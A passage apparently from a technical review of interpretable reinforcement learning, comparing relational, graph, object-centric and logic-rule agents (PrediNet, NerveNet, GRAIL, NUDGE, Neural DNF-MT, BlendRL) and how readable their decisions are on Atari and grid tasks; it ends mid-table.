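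StarCraft II, which has more than 100 possible actions and hides part of the map, is closer to what most people would call complex. On seven small scenarios from the game, the relational agent outscored a human grandmaster in four. The agent without relational rounds also outscored the grandmaster in two of those four and tied in a third, so relations account for only part of the relational agent's success. Compared with the agent without relational rounds, the relational agent scored much higher in one battle scenario (736 points to 602) but slightly lower in a resource-gathering one (4,906 to 5,055).

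Zambaldi and colleagues also tested agents trained with two soldiers by giving them five. The best relational agent adapted better than the agent it was compared with, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. They interpreted the weights only in Box-World, so their claim to have found readable relations is based only on the simpler game.

### Relations as explicit numbers

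An attention weight shows how much one entity reads from another, but it does not measure any relation between them. PrediNet, a network architecture that Shanahan and colleagues introduced in 2019, does compute such a measurement. It uses attention to pick out two entities, $e_1$ and $e_2$, places both on a set of learned scales $w_i$, and subtracts:

$$d_i = w_i \cdot e_1 - w_i \cdot e_2$$

If one scale happened to measure horizontal position from left to right, a negative difference would mean that $e_1$ is to the left of $e_2$. PrediNet uses the same scales for every pair it picks out, so the differences can be compared across pairs.

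In *Relational-Grid-World*, Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020) were the first to build PrediNet into an agent that makes a series of decisions. They compared it with the attention network of Zambaldi and colleagues on small Box-World levels with one or two locks. PrediNet trained faster and was briefly ahead, but the attention network eventually solved more levels.

They also designed an environment, a 10 by 10 grid with a sword, an enemy, a pit, walls, and an exit worth 10 points. The agent loses a point if it meets the enemy before picking up the sword. In some layouts the enemy blocks the best route, and in others fetching the sword wastes time, so the agent has to consider how the objects relate. The attention network did slightly better in the layout without penalties from pits and mountains, and the two were close in the other. Both got worse as training went on. Some agents began walking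 into walls, which earned no reward or penalty.

According to the paper's text, the agent used four pairs of entities and 32 scales, which makes 128 relation values for each decision. None of these values has a name, and Kucuksubasi and Surer left visualising them to future work. Training failed when they discarded the sign of each difference, which suggests that the agent relied on direction as well as distance, but this doesn't show what any individual scale measures.

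### Why a link stops naming a relation

With a graph network, the designer can specify the relations in advance. Each object is a node, and links join objects that are related. *NerveNet* (Wang and colleagues, 2018) represents a simulated robot this way, with a node for each body part and a link wherever two parts join. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) describes NerveNet as probably the first policy built as a graph network, and notes that it outperformed ordinary networks and adapted better to changes such as a disabled limb.

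Each node holds a list of numbers that the network updates in rounds. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the general formula:

$$f_{i+1}(v) = \mathrm{comb}_i\Big(f_i(v),\ \mathrm{agg}_i\big(\{\!\{\, f_i(w) \mid w \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_i(v)$ is the list at node $v$ after $i$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function agg combines the neighbours' lists into one, for instance by adding them, and comb merges the result with the node's own list. Researchers call this procedure message passing. After the last round, NerveNet computes the force for each joint from the list at the corresponding node.

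Before the first round, a link between the submarine and the shark concerns only those two objects. This changes quickly. Suppose four objects form a chain, from the oxygen gauge to the submarine, the shark and the diver, and each node's new value is simply the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The value at the shark's node then comes from these sources:

| Rounds completed | Shark | Submarine | Diver | Gauge |
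|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 22% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% | 27% | 13% |

In the third round, the submarine's node receives information from the shark's node, but only 39% of that information originally came from the shark. Another 28% came from the diver, which has no link to the submarine. If the link from shark to submarine matters for the action, the cause could be the shark, the diver, or both. Real networks use learned functions instead of averages, so nobody can read off percentages like these.

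Zambaldi and colleagues' agent mixes its entities even faster, because all of them interact in every round. Adding each entity's old numbers back in slows the mixing but doesn't stop it. In Box-World, one round was enough when wrong branches were short, but long branches required more. Since each extra round mixes the entities further, the links are harder to interpret in levels that demand more planning.

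A network may not depend on the relations drawn in its graph. In *My Body is a Cage*, Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020) replaced the robot's body plan with graphs that had little to do with its body, including a star, in which every part links directly to one centre, and a line, in which the parts form a single chain. NerveNet did about equally well with all of them, and the star was marginally best. A related design, Shared Modular Policies, did as well with the star as with the real body plan, but worse with the line. Kurin and colleagues suspected that information gets lost each time it passes from one node to the next, and that the star's short paths can therefore make up for its mismatch with the body.

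A link between two body parts in a drawing of NerveNet, such as the hip and knee, is weak evidence that one moves because of what the other is doing, since in the experiment a network with anatomically meaningless links performs equally well. The agents may still use anatomy, because each node's input also includes the type of body part and its position. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a well-known problem that the best structure for passing messages may differ from the structure of the input.

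Kurin and colleagues then built an agent, Amorpheus, that links every body part to every other through attention and learns the weights of these links. It clearly outperformed both older designs. Its attention weights rose and fell in step with the robot's gait, and at one point the weights from other body parts to an upper leg increased as the leg neared the ground. These rhythms usually appeared in the first layer, where information from different body parts has not yet mixed. Kurin and colleagues did not test whether the rhythms influence the robot's movements.

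### Where the objects come from

A predicate such as left_of(submarine, diver) avoids the mixing because it refers to the same two objects every time the agent uses it. But the agent then needs an object-centric state. For Atari games, *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses OCAtari, a tool that extracts the objects and their positions from the running game's memory, so the agent doesn't have to recognise anything on the screen. A robot in a kitchen has no such memory and would need another way to identify objects.

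If the game's memory isn't available, a separate network has to find the objects in the picture. It can learn to do this from pictures in which people have marked the objects. In object discovery, it learns without such labels, for example by rebuilding each picture from a few separate parts, each of which tends to represent one object. Such a network may separate the shark from the water without identifying it as a shark or indicating that sharks are dangerous.

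Small error rates add up when there are many objects. If a detector has a 98% chance of finding each object and its mistakes are independent, it will find every object in a ten-object frame about 82% of the time. If it misses a shark, the agent may steer the submarine into it. The explanation "no shark was near" would then be faithful, because the agent acted on that input, but false about the game. A reader who wants to know why the submarine crashed also needs to know why the detector missed the shark.

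### The agent that watched the wrong paddle

Named objects can also make it easier to spot when an agent acts for a bad reason. In a concept-bottleneck agent, the part that chooses the action receives only named quantities, such as the height of the ball or its distance from the paddle. A person can then see which quantities the choice depends on, and remove one to find out whether the agent still plays well.

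In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues used agents of this kind to uncover a mistake in how agents play Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is from the opponent's paddle. According to Shindo and colleagues, deep agents often do this instead of tracking the ball, and play poorly after even slight changes to the game. While the opponent behaves as usual, an onlooker sees the agent move its paddle to meet the ball and has little reason to suspect that it is following the other paddle.

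In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues found that many trained agents fail on simplified versions of their own games, where a human player would expect to do better. If an agent relies on a shortcut, the simplification may remove the cue it was using. Such a failure proves that the agent depended on something the researchers changed, but finding out what takes further tests. These results support object-centric designs, because a person can suspect that an agent relies on an object, such as the opponent's paddle, only if the explanation has a term for it. They also show that an agent's real reason may be one that no sensible player would think of.

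### What "left of" means in three games

Even a perfect list of objects doesn't determine when a predicate is true. That depends on the predicate's grounding, which is the link between a symbol and the situations that make it true. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, "left of the ladder" is useful only when the player and the ladder are on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the relevant relation is the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags farther down the slope.

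Designers of earlier agents usually wrote a separate function for each predicate in each game. In *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020), a network had already learned two predicates for block positions from images of 64 by 64 pixels. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* notes that these experiments used only four or five blocks, which leaves open whether the method works on larger problems.

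GRAIL, Shindo and colleagues' system, learns the functions while it plays. For each predicate, a small neural network $v$ takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, as fractions of the screen's width and height, and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

A logical policy uses these values in rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". Calculating one value by hand would take 2,208 multiplications, or about six hours at ten seconds each. But the function has only two inputs, so a researcher can draw its entire output as a heatmap around the ladder, and anyone can then look up the value for a given position. Unlike an attention map, which shows one moment in the game, this heatmap covers every position the player could take.

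### Why reward alone lets left and right swap

An agent trained on reward can play well even when its predicates have the wrong names. One of the two agents below uses "left" where the other uses "right", and their rules are reversed as well.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left_of is true when the player is | to the left of the ladder | to the right of the ladder |
| right_of is true when the player is | to the right of the ladder | to the left of the ladder |
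| Rule for going right | if left_of | if right_of |
| Rule for going left | if right_of | if left_of |
| Player is to the left of the ladder | goes right | goes right |

Both agents reach the ladder and earn the same reward, so training on reward does not favor A over B. Someone who read B's rules and took the names in them literally would conclude that B runs away from ladders.

Shindo and colleagues keep the rules fixed while GRAIL learns the functions. If a rule ties left_of to going right, keeping that rule fixed should prevent a complete swap of meanings, because the player would otherwise walk the wrong way. But through this rule, reward trains left_of to be true when going right pays off, which is not quite the same as when the player is left of a ladder. A function that was true whenever going right was a good idea, for any reason, could earn just as much reward.

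GRAIL therefore has a second source of guidance. A large language model receives a description of the game and writes a short computer program for each predicate, which gives a generic version $g$ of its meaning. During training, GRAIL compares the learned function $v$ with the generic one at 49 by 49 different offsets between the objects. The alignment loss is the average disagreement over all predicates in the set $P$ and all $K^2$ offsets, with $K = 49$:

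$$L^{\mathrm{CA}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{r,c} -\Big[\,g \log v + (1-g)\log(1-v)\,\Big]$$

At an offset where the generic function gives 1, a learned value of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while a value of 0.1 adds 2.30. Swapping left and right would incur the larger penalty over much of the grid. GRAIL adds this loss to the usual one, which rewards good play:

$$L = L^{\mathrm{play}} + \left(1 - \gamma_{\mathrm{CA}}\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c_{\mathrm{CA}}\, L^{\mathrm{CA}}$$

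The coefficient $c_{\mathrm{CA}}$ sets how strongly the generic meaning counts, and $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. If $\gamma_{\mathrm{CA}}$ is 1, the influence of the generic meaning falls to zero by the end of training. The language model then prevents gross confusion early on, and the game determines the details later.

### Learning the words before the game

If an agent learned its rules and their predicates at the same time, it could not identify which rules were useful until the predicates meant something, but the predicates would receive feedback only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues deal with this circular problem by training in two stages.

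GRAIL first trains only the logical policy's functions, for 10 million steps with all enemies removed. In this stage, the agent earns rewards only for the main goals, such as rescuing six divers in Seaquest or reaching the kangaroo's child at the top of the screen. GRAIL then freezes the learned functions, brings the enemies back and trains for another 60 million steps. During these steps, a neural policy shares control with the logical one, a design taken from an earlier system, BlendRL.

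This procedure matters for the claim of Glanois and colleagues because the agent learns what its spatial words mean in a game without enemies. The heatmaps from this stage are therefore not evidence that the same method would produce readable meanings in the full, more complex game. GRAIL also learns only the grounding, since the designers supply the list of predicates, the objects, and the rules, which a language model writes.

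The scores below come from the simplified games and are averages over three training runs. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Source of the functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned with guidance from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
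| Learned with guidance from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the generic meanings nor reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as guided learning, so a good score there isn't evidence that the predicates mean what their names suggest. In Skiing, the agent guided by Claude did better than Claude's unchanged functions, while the agent guided by GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o's own functions.

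In the full games, scoring points sometimes conflicted with reaching the main goal. In Kangaroo, the agent guided by Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert functions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert functions scored the most, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while the agent guided by GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game. A reader might therefore find sensible predicates about divers in an agent that never rescues all six.

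### When a readable name misleads

The heatmaps show that the learned meanings fit the games. In Kangaroo, left_of_ladder is true along a horizontal band at the height of the ladder's platform, which neither language model's version had captured properly. In Skiing, with guidance from Claude, left_of_flag is true in a diagonal region above and to the left of the flag, because the player has to start steering before reaching the gate. In the full version of Seaquest, the region where close_by_enemy is true stretches sideways, as one might expect, since enemies enter from the left and right.

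These adaptations make the predicates' names less accurate. Someone told that the skier turned "because it was left of the flag" would expect the same turn when the skier is level with the flag, but the learned predicate may be false there. Shindo and colleagues found that agents in Kangaroo reached more goals as their predicate functions moved away from the language model's generic ones. Predicates that improve play thus depart from the ordinary meaning of their names, so a reader needs the heatmap as well as the rule. Readers can manage this with a handful of spatial predicates, but a relation that involves speed or several objects would have too many inputs for a single picture.

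Some learned meanings were wrong, even though the agents scored reasonably well. In several Kangaroo agents, left_of_ladder and right_of_ladder became true near an unrelated ladder on a different platform. In others, on_ladder tended to be true near the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down. Shindo and colleagues attribute this to the large reward for reaching the top. If so, a rule that appears to be about standing on a ladder is partly about being close to the reward.

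Shindo and colleagues report that such errors typically occur when the alignment coefficient is too low. Raising it brings the predicates closer to their ordinary meanings. If it is too high, however, the agent is tied to generic definitions, which in Kangaroo resulted in less than a third of the experts' score.

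## Do logical rules give each decision a single reading?

Shindo and colleagues' agent follows rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", and a heatmap shows when each predicate is true. The rules could leave a decision ambiguous even if every predicate meant exactly what its name suggests, because most agents that learn logical rules attach a weight to each one, and several weighted rules can favour the same action. Logical designs are the last of the three families that Glanois and colleagues judged insufficient. Whether they give a clear reason for a decision depends largely on what happens to the weights.

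### What an action rule looks like

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, give this rule for Getout, a game in which the agent needs a key:

$$\mathrm{right}(\mathrm{agent}) \leftarrow \mathrm{type}(O_1,\mathrm{agent}),\ \mathrm{type}(O_2,\mathrm{key}),\ \neg\,\mathrm{has\_key}(O_1),\ \mathrm{on\_right}(O_2,O_1)$$

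In words, the agent should go right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. The action is to the left of the arrow, and the conditions, which must all hold, are to the right. The symbol ¬ means "not". The variables $O_1$ and $O_2$ make this a first-order rule. Without them, the agent would need a separate rule for every object that might be a key.

An agent may have several rules for the same action, each with its own reason. If every condition is strictly true or false, a reader can check which rules hold at a given moment. When only the rule about the key holds, it explains why the agent went right. When two rules for going right hold, either would have been enough, as in the air-or-shark policy, but the reader can still work out which changes to the scene would have led to a different action.

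### How an agent learns rules

Inductive logic programming is the search for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Traditional methods try out whole rules, so they can't use the small numerical adjustments that train neural networks. In 2018, Evans and Grefenstette introduced ∂ILP, which can use them because it generates many candidate rules in advance and learns a weight for each. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) applied the approach to agents that learn from reward.

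The agent receives the state as a list of facts, such as on(a, floor), each with a truth value between 0 and 1. The designer supplies rule templates, which set how many objects a rule's conclusion refers to, how many extra variables its conditions may use, and whether those conditions may include invented predicates. An invented predicate is an auxiliary concept, such as "block that is free to move", whose definition is learned during training. The system then generates every rule that fits each template. For each place in the policy, a softmax turns the candidate rules' scores into weights that add up to 1, so raising one rule's score lowers the weights of the others.

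To draw conclusions, the system applies all the candidates at once. If $e$ is the list of current truth values and $h_{n,j}(e)$ the conclusions of candidate $j$ for place $n$, one round of inference gives:

$$g(e) = \Big(\bigoplus_n \sum_j w_{n,j}\, h_{n,j}(e)\Big) + e_0 \qquad\text{with}\qquad a \oplus b = a + b - ab$$

The system takes a weighted average of the competing candidates, combines different places with a soft "or", written ⊕, and then adds back the original facts $e_0$. It repeats these steps for several rounds because some rules build on others. For example, an action rule that uses an invented predicate can't take effect until an earlier round has given that predicate a value.

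The last step turns the values of the actions into probabilities. If the values add up to 1 or more, each action's probability is proportional to its value. If they add up to less than 1, the agent divides the difference evenly among all actions. With ordinary proportional probabilities, an agent could act almost with certainty on values of 0.02 and 0.0001, so nothing would push the weight of a good rule towards 1. Under Jiang and Luo's formula, such an agent would act almost at random and receive little reward, so training pushes the weights of good rules towards 1, which makes the rules easier to read.

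Training uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers it for actions that led to less. Every step from facts to probabilities is smooth arithmetic, so training can calculate how each rule's weight affected the outcome and adjust the weight.

### What the first agents learned

Jiang and Luo tested the method on three tasks with four blocks and on cliff-walking, where the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid without stepping off a cliff. The agent gained 1 point for success and lost 0.02 for each step before it. They compared it with a small neural network agent, then tested both on larger versions of the tasks without retraining.

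| Task | Rules, as trained | Network, as trained | Rules, larger version | Network, larger version | Best possible, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out a column of blocks | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack all blocks | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Put one block on another | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff-walking | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |

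The larger versions had seven blocks or a 7 by 7 grid. The network failed on them completely, but part of its disadvantage was that it received positions as input, while the other agent received ready-made relations such as on(a, b). In a windy version of cliff-walking, the network did better than the rules when they started from new points on the original grid.

The rules for stacking are readable with some effort. The action rule refers to two invented predicates, which in turn refer to two more, one of which has no meaningful interpretation by itself. After substituting all the definitions, a reader can see that the policy is to move a free block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high, and that no rule applies when all the blocks are on the floor. Training games began in that position, so the agent had to start with random moves.

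### When two rules share the credit

In cliff-walking, training did not converge on a single rule for going down. One candidate ended up with a weight of 0.561 and another with 0.411. The split is harmless because both amount to "go down if you are in the rightmost column", but it would be a problem if the two rules implied different reasons for going down.

Suppose a Seaquest agent has one rule for surfacing when oxygen is low and another for surfacing when a shark is close. The condition about oxygen has a truth value of 0.8 and its rule a weight of 0.75, which gives 0.6. The shark is certainly close, but its rule has a weight of only 0.5, which gives 0.5. The soft "or" combines them:

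$$0.6 + 0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

Neither rule alone produces 0.8. Whether the agent would still surface without one of them depends on the value of the next best action, say "down", if the agent always takes the action with the highest value:

| Value of "down" | With a full tank ("up" = 0.5) | With no shark ("up" = 0.6) | What surfacing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | up | up | either rule |
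| 0.55 | down | up | the air rule |
| 0.70 | down | down | both rules |

The rules and their weights are the same in every row. Someone who reads them as "surface if oxygen is low or a shark is close" would predict the agent's behavior correctly only in the first row. In the last row, the agent surfaces only if both conditions hold, as if the rule said "and" instead of "or".

Rules for different actions can also conflict. Jiang and Luo's cliff-walking agent has a rule, with a weight of 0.990, for going right from any row above the bottom one. In the rightmost column, this rule applies together with the rules for going down. The formula for action probabilities then makes the agent go down about half the time and walk into the wall the other half. That should add about one step per game, which roughly matches the gap between the agent's score of 0.862 and the best possible score of 0.880.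 The rules explain the odds correctly, but they don't explain why the agent goes down on one occasion and right on another.

Delfosse and colleagues' system, NUDGE, combines rules for the same action in a way that leaves less room for mixing. It uses a smooth approximation of the maximum:

$$\mathrm{val}(a) = \eta \log \sum_i \exp(v_i/\eta)$$

When the smoothing parameter $\eta$ is 0.1, values of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.63 rather than 0.8. The strongest rule accounts for nearly all of the result, so the action rarely needs both rules.

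### Why the candidates multiply

Ambiguous weights are one obstacle in complex environments, and the number of possible rules is another. Suppose an agent has five predicates that each relate two objects, and a rule may use three variables. Each predicate can take its variables in nine ways, so there are 45 possible conditions. The number of ways to combine them grows quickly:

| Conditions in the rule | With 5 predicates | With 10 predicates |
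|---|---|---|
| 2 | 990 | 4,005 |
| 3 | 14,190 | 117,480 |
| 4 | 148,995 | 2,555,190 |

A policy needs several rules, which multiplies the possibilities again. ∂ILP gave a weight to each combination of rules, so a predicate defined by two rules with 990 candidates each would need 980,100 weights. Jiang and Luo gave weights to individual rules instead, which would reduce this to 1,980. Objects add to the computation because the system has to check each rule for every way of filling its variables. With the 35 objects that fit in a Seaquest frame, three variables can be filled with different objects in 39,270 ways. Checking 990 rules on all of them takes nearly 39 million evaluations per round.

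NUDGE searches only part of this space, guided by a trained neural network. It starts from very short rules and adds one condition at a time. It scores each rule by building a policy from that rule alone and measuring how closely the policy's action probabilities match the network's over a set of states. It keeps the best rules and extends them again. If it kept ten rules with two conditions each, it would have to score at most 430 rules with three conditions, rather than 14,190. NUDGE then learns weights for the rules it has kept from reward.

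In the finished agent, the rules choose the actions instead of the network, so they are the actual policy rather than an imitation of one. However, the search may discard a good rule for situations that the network handles badly, because that rule will get a low score. Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on two Atari games and three environments of their own, and reported that it could compete with purely neural agents.

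*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) avoids listing candidates. Its network stores each predicate as a table of truth values, with one entry for each object or for each ordered pair or triple of objects. Each layer computes new tables from the previous ones. A small neural network, shared across all objects or pairs, replaces "and", "or" and "not". The layer takes the highest truth value over all blocks to express "some block is on x", and the lowest to express "every block is on x". Two layers are enough to compute whether a block can be moved, which is true if it isn't the ground and nothing is on it.

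The computation this design needs grows with the square of the number of predicates rather than exponentially, but it still rises steeply with the number of objects that a single predicate relates. After training with at most 12 blocks, the network solved every test with 50 blocks in a version of the blocks world where ∂ILP could not run. It also learned to sort lists of 50 numbers.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the network's learned rules exist only implicitly, in its weights, and they left extracting readable ones to future work. They could recognise selection sort or bubble sort in some sorting agents, depending on the training run, but that is an interpretation of behaviour. The tables between the first and last layers have no names, so nobody can say which concept made the agent swap two numbers. Among the logical designs, this one most strongly supports the claim of Glanois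 and colleagues, because the network gained its reach by giving up written rules.

### Turning weights into hard rules

One way to remove the ambiguity of soft weights is to round them so that each condition counts either fully or not at all. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) designed a network for this purpose in *Neural DNF-MT*. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing logic as an "or" of several "ands". The network needs no supplied rule templates. It has a layer of units that behave like "and", followed by a layer of units that behave like "or", with one "or" unit for each action.

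Each input $x_i$ is 1 if a condition is true and −1 if it is false. A unit computes:

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, and a positive result counts as true. The unit works as an "and" when $\delta = 1$ and as an "or" when $\delta = -1$. Suppose an "and" unit has a weight of 6 on "oxygen is low" and −6 on "a shark is above". Its $\beta$ is 6 − 12 = −6. If oxygen is low and no shark is above, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the unit is true. If oxygen is not low and there is still no shark above, the sum is −6 + 6 − 6 = −6, so the unit is false.

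During training, $\delta$ starts near zero and grows, because the network may learn nothing if the units are strict from the start. Extra penalties push the weights of the "or" layer towards −6, 0 or 6 and discourage the network from making more than one action true. After training, the conversion removes every connection the policy doesn't need, sets small weights to zero and the rest to 6 or −6, and writes each unit as a rule. The full version of *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) proves that a network with only these weights always agrees with its logic program, so any change in behaviour comes from the rounding, not the translation.

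For a short corridor in which one cell reverses the controls, a converted program has two rules: go left in cell 1, and go right everywhere else. This meets all three tests for a clear explanation. In a harder version, the agent sees only whether there are walls beside it and can't recognise the special cell. Its program contains probabilities, such as 0.581 for left and 0.419 for right when there is no wall on either side. These probabilities have a clear explanation, but the agent uses them to pick each step at random.

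In another environment, Door Corridor, the agent sees a 3 by 3 patch of the grid in front of it and has to open three doors. Part of the network invents the predicates from the picture. In one converted program, the agent opens a door when a closed one is directly ahead, as a person would expect, but it moves forward when there is a wall in the top right corner of its view. This rule works in the corridor, but a wall in that position would not normally be a reason to move forward elsewhere. Baugh and colleagues present these predicate definitions as one possible set, so a readable rule may rest on a concept that can be described in more than one way.

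An editing experiment gives good evidence that these rules control the agent. Baugh and colleagues changed the task so that the agent had to use its door-opening action on the goal instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed the changed one. After the researchers edited a few lines of the logic program and turned it back into a network, the agent finished in the fewest possible steps without further training.

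### What the rounding costs

The full version of the paper reports the average returns below. In Blackjack, Taxi and the corridor with hidden positions, the agents pick actions at random, weighted by each action's probability.

| Environment | Ordinary network | Logic network before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position visible | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Five-cell corridor, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
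| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

Conversion did not reduce performance in the simplest tasks. In Blackjack, the agents won 40.8% of games, down from 42.2% before conversion, and their preferred action differed from a standard strategy in 28% of situations, up from 21%. In Taxi, where the agent drives a passenger to a hotel on a small grid, two of the ten converted agents sometimes ran out of time, which the average doesn't show. Baugh and colleagues could not train the logic network on Taxi directly, so they had it copy an ordinary network. In Door Corridor, 6 of 32 training runs never learned the task, and 25 of the other 26 produced a working program.

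In the run that failed to convert, rounding changed a decision. Any of three conditions could contribute to one action, with weights of 4.33, 1.29 and 0.76. At one moment, only the condition with the smallest weight held, and the action's value was −0.86, which counts as false. Rounding raised all three weights to 6, so that condition alone was enough to make the action true. Another action was also true, so the program gave two actions at once.

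*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, traces part of the loss to "and" units that contain several rules. In its example, a unit has five conditions with weights of size 6, 2, 2, 2 and 6. The unit is true if both conditions of weight 6 hold and at least two of the other three do. Rounding turns this into a single rule that requires all five. The paper instead splits the unit into three rules, each of which leaves out a different condition of weight 2. Together, the three rules reproduce the unit's behaviour exactly for true-or-false inputs.

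They tested the method on classification tasks, not on agents. It brings the program closer to the network but can also make the program much longer. Suppose a unit has one condition with a weight of 6 and ten with a weight of 0.55, and it is true when the heavy condition and at least five of the light ones hold. Writing this out exactly takes 252 rules, because a list of hard rules must include every sufficient combination, whereas a network can combine many small weights in one step.

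Length was already a problem in the original programs. One for Blackjack has 37 ordinary rules and 201 more that assign probabilities, although a player can face only about 280 situations. A table of every situation would be only slightly longer and much easier to use. In Taxi, the agent knows its situation only as a number from 0 to 499, and a single rule lists well over a hundred numbers to which it does not apply. A computer running such a program had not finished one game after 30 minutes. These programs are precise, but nobody could work out an action from them in reasonable time. Much of the trouble in Taxi comes from the input, because a state number does not describe any objects or relations that a short rule could use.

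### Rules inferred from behaviour

Another way to get hard rules is to fit them to an agent's observed behavior. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, using Wumpus World, a 4 by 4 grid with gold, pits and a monster. The agent perceives a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. The researchers trained three neural agents and wrote a fourth as a logic program that records which cells are safe. For each agent, they trained a decision tree to predict the next action from what the agent currently perceived, and read each path through the tree as a rule.

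| Agent | Games won | Rules extracted | Rules similar to the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 31.5% | 12 | 4 |
| Network with more reward for exploring | 38.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Network with a memory of past perceptions | 45.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic program | 50.8% | 9 | – |

Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that better networks reason more like the logic agent. The evidence for this is weak, because their similarity measure, as they define it, compares only the conditions of two rules. At the entrance, with no gold and no breeze, the logic agent's extracted rule is to turn, while the exploring network's rule is to move forward. The two rules share three of four conditions, enough to count as a match even though they prescribe different actions.

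The result for the logic agent is more informative because its true rules are known. The tree fitted to its actions predicted only about 70% of them, no better than the trees for the neural agents. The tree received the agent's current perceptions but not its record of safe cells, so it produced rules like "turn if there is a breeze", when the program turns because it has identified a better cell in another direction. Clear rules fitted to an agent's actions can therefore misrepresent how it decides, even when its real rules are available to read. The extracted rules also changed when the researchers repeated the extraction to compare grid sizes, with the same agent yielding seven rules on the 4 by 4 grid instead of nine.

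### Weighted rules in Atari games

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted rules to Seaquest and two other Atari games. Its system, also called GRAIL but different from Shindo and colleagues', learns by imitating recordings of a human player rather than by trial and error. One network estimates from the screen whether facts such as close(player, enemy) are true. Another predicts where a person would look, based on eye-tracking data from the recordings. People wrote the predicates and rules for each game, and training sets only the rules' weights.

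The system multiplies the truth value of each fact by a gaze score, which is high if the player would probably look at the objects involved. This makes the agent less likely to learn to rely on irrelevant objects. The table gives average scores over 50 test runs.

| Game | Neural imitation | Rules without gaze | Rules with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 454 | 502 |
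| Freeway | 29.7 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

Gaze made a large difference in Asterix, but in Seaquest the improvement was small compared with the variation between runs. The Seaquest score of 502 points is about a tenth of what the unreadable agent in *Graying the black box* scored, though the comparison is rough because that agent learned from its own play and had more actions to choose from. The rules clearly helped in both games, which shows that weighted logic can work from Atari images when people supply the vocabulary and the rules.

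Prabhakar and colleagues measured scores, learning from fewer recordings, and performance with more objects, but not whether a person can tell from the rules why the agent acted. Their system scores each action by its strongest rule, which avoids the soft "or" at that step, but the gaze scores create a different ambiguity. If close(player, enemy) has a truth value of 0.9 and a gaze score of 0.44, the rules receive their product, about 0.40. A truth value of 0.55 and a gaze score of 0.72 give the same result. An enemy that is almost certainly close but draws little attention has the same effect as one that may not be close but draws a lot. An explanation that reports only the combined value can't distinguish these cases, although the system computes both numbers and could display them separately.

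## Is it enough for only the high-level choices to be readable?

Agents that use rules to choose every action often play badly in busy games. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists a Seaquest score of 64 points for NUDGE, an agent of this kind, and 4,425 for a human player. Lining up a shot or slipping past a shark takes small, quick adjustments that people find hard to write as rules. Two kinds of design therefore use rules for part of the decision and neural networks for the rest. In one, rules and a network both rate the actions, and the agent averages the ratings. In the other, rules choose a goal, and a network trained for that goal chooses the action.

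### Averaging rules with a network

BlendRL runs two policies side by side. A neural policy reads the picture $x$, while a logical policy applies weighted rules to the object-centric state $z$. Each gives every action a probability, and the agent combines the two:

$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi^{\text{neural}}(x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi^{\text{logic}}(z)$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the network's share of control. Suppose it is 0.6, the network prefers to fire, and the rules prefer to go up:

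| | Up | Fire | All other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
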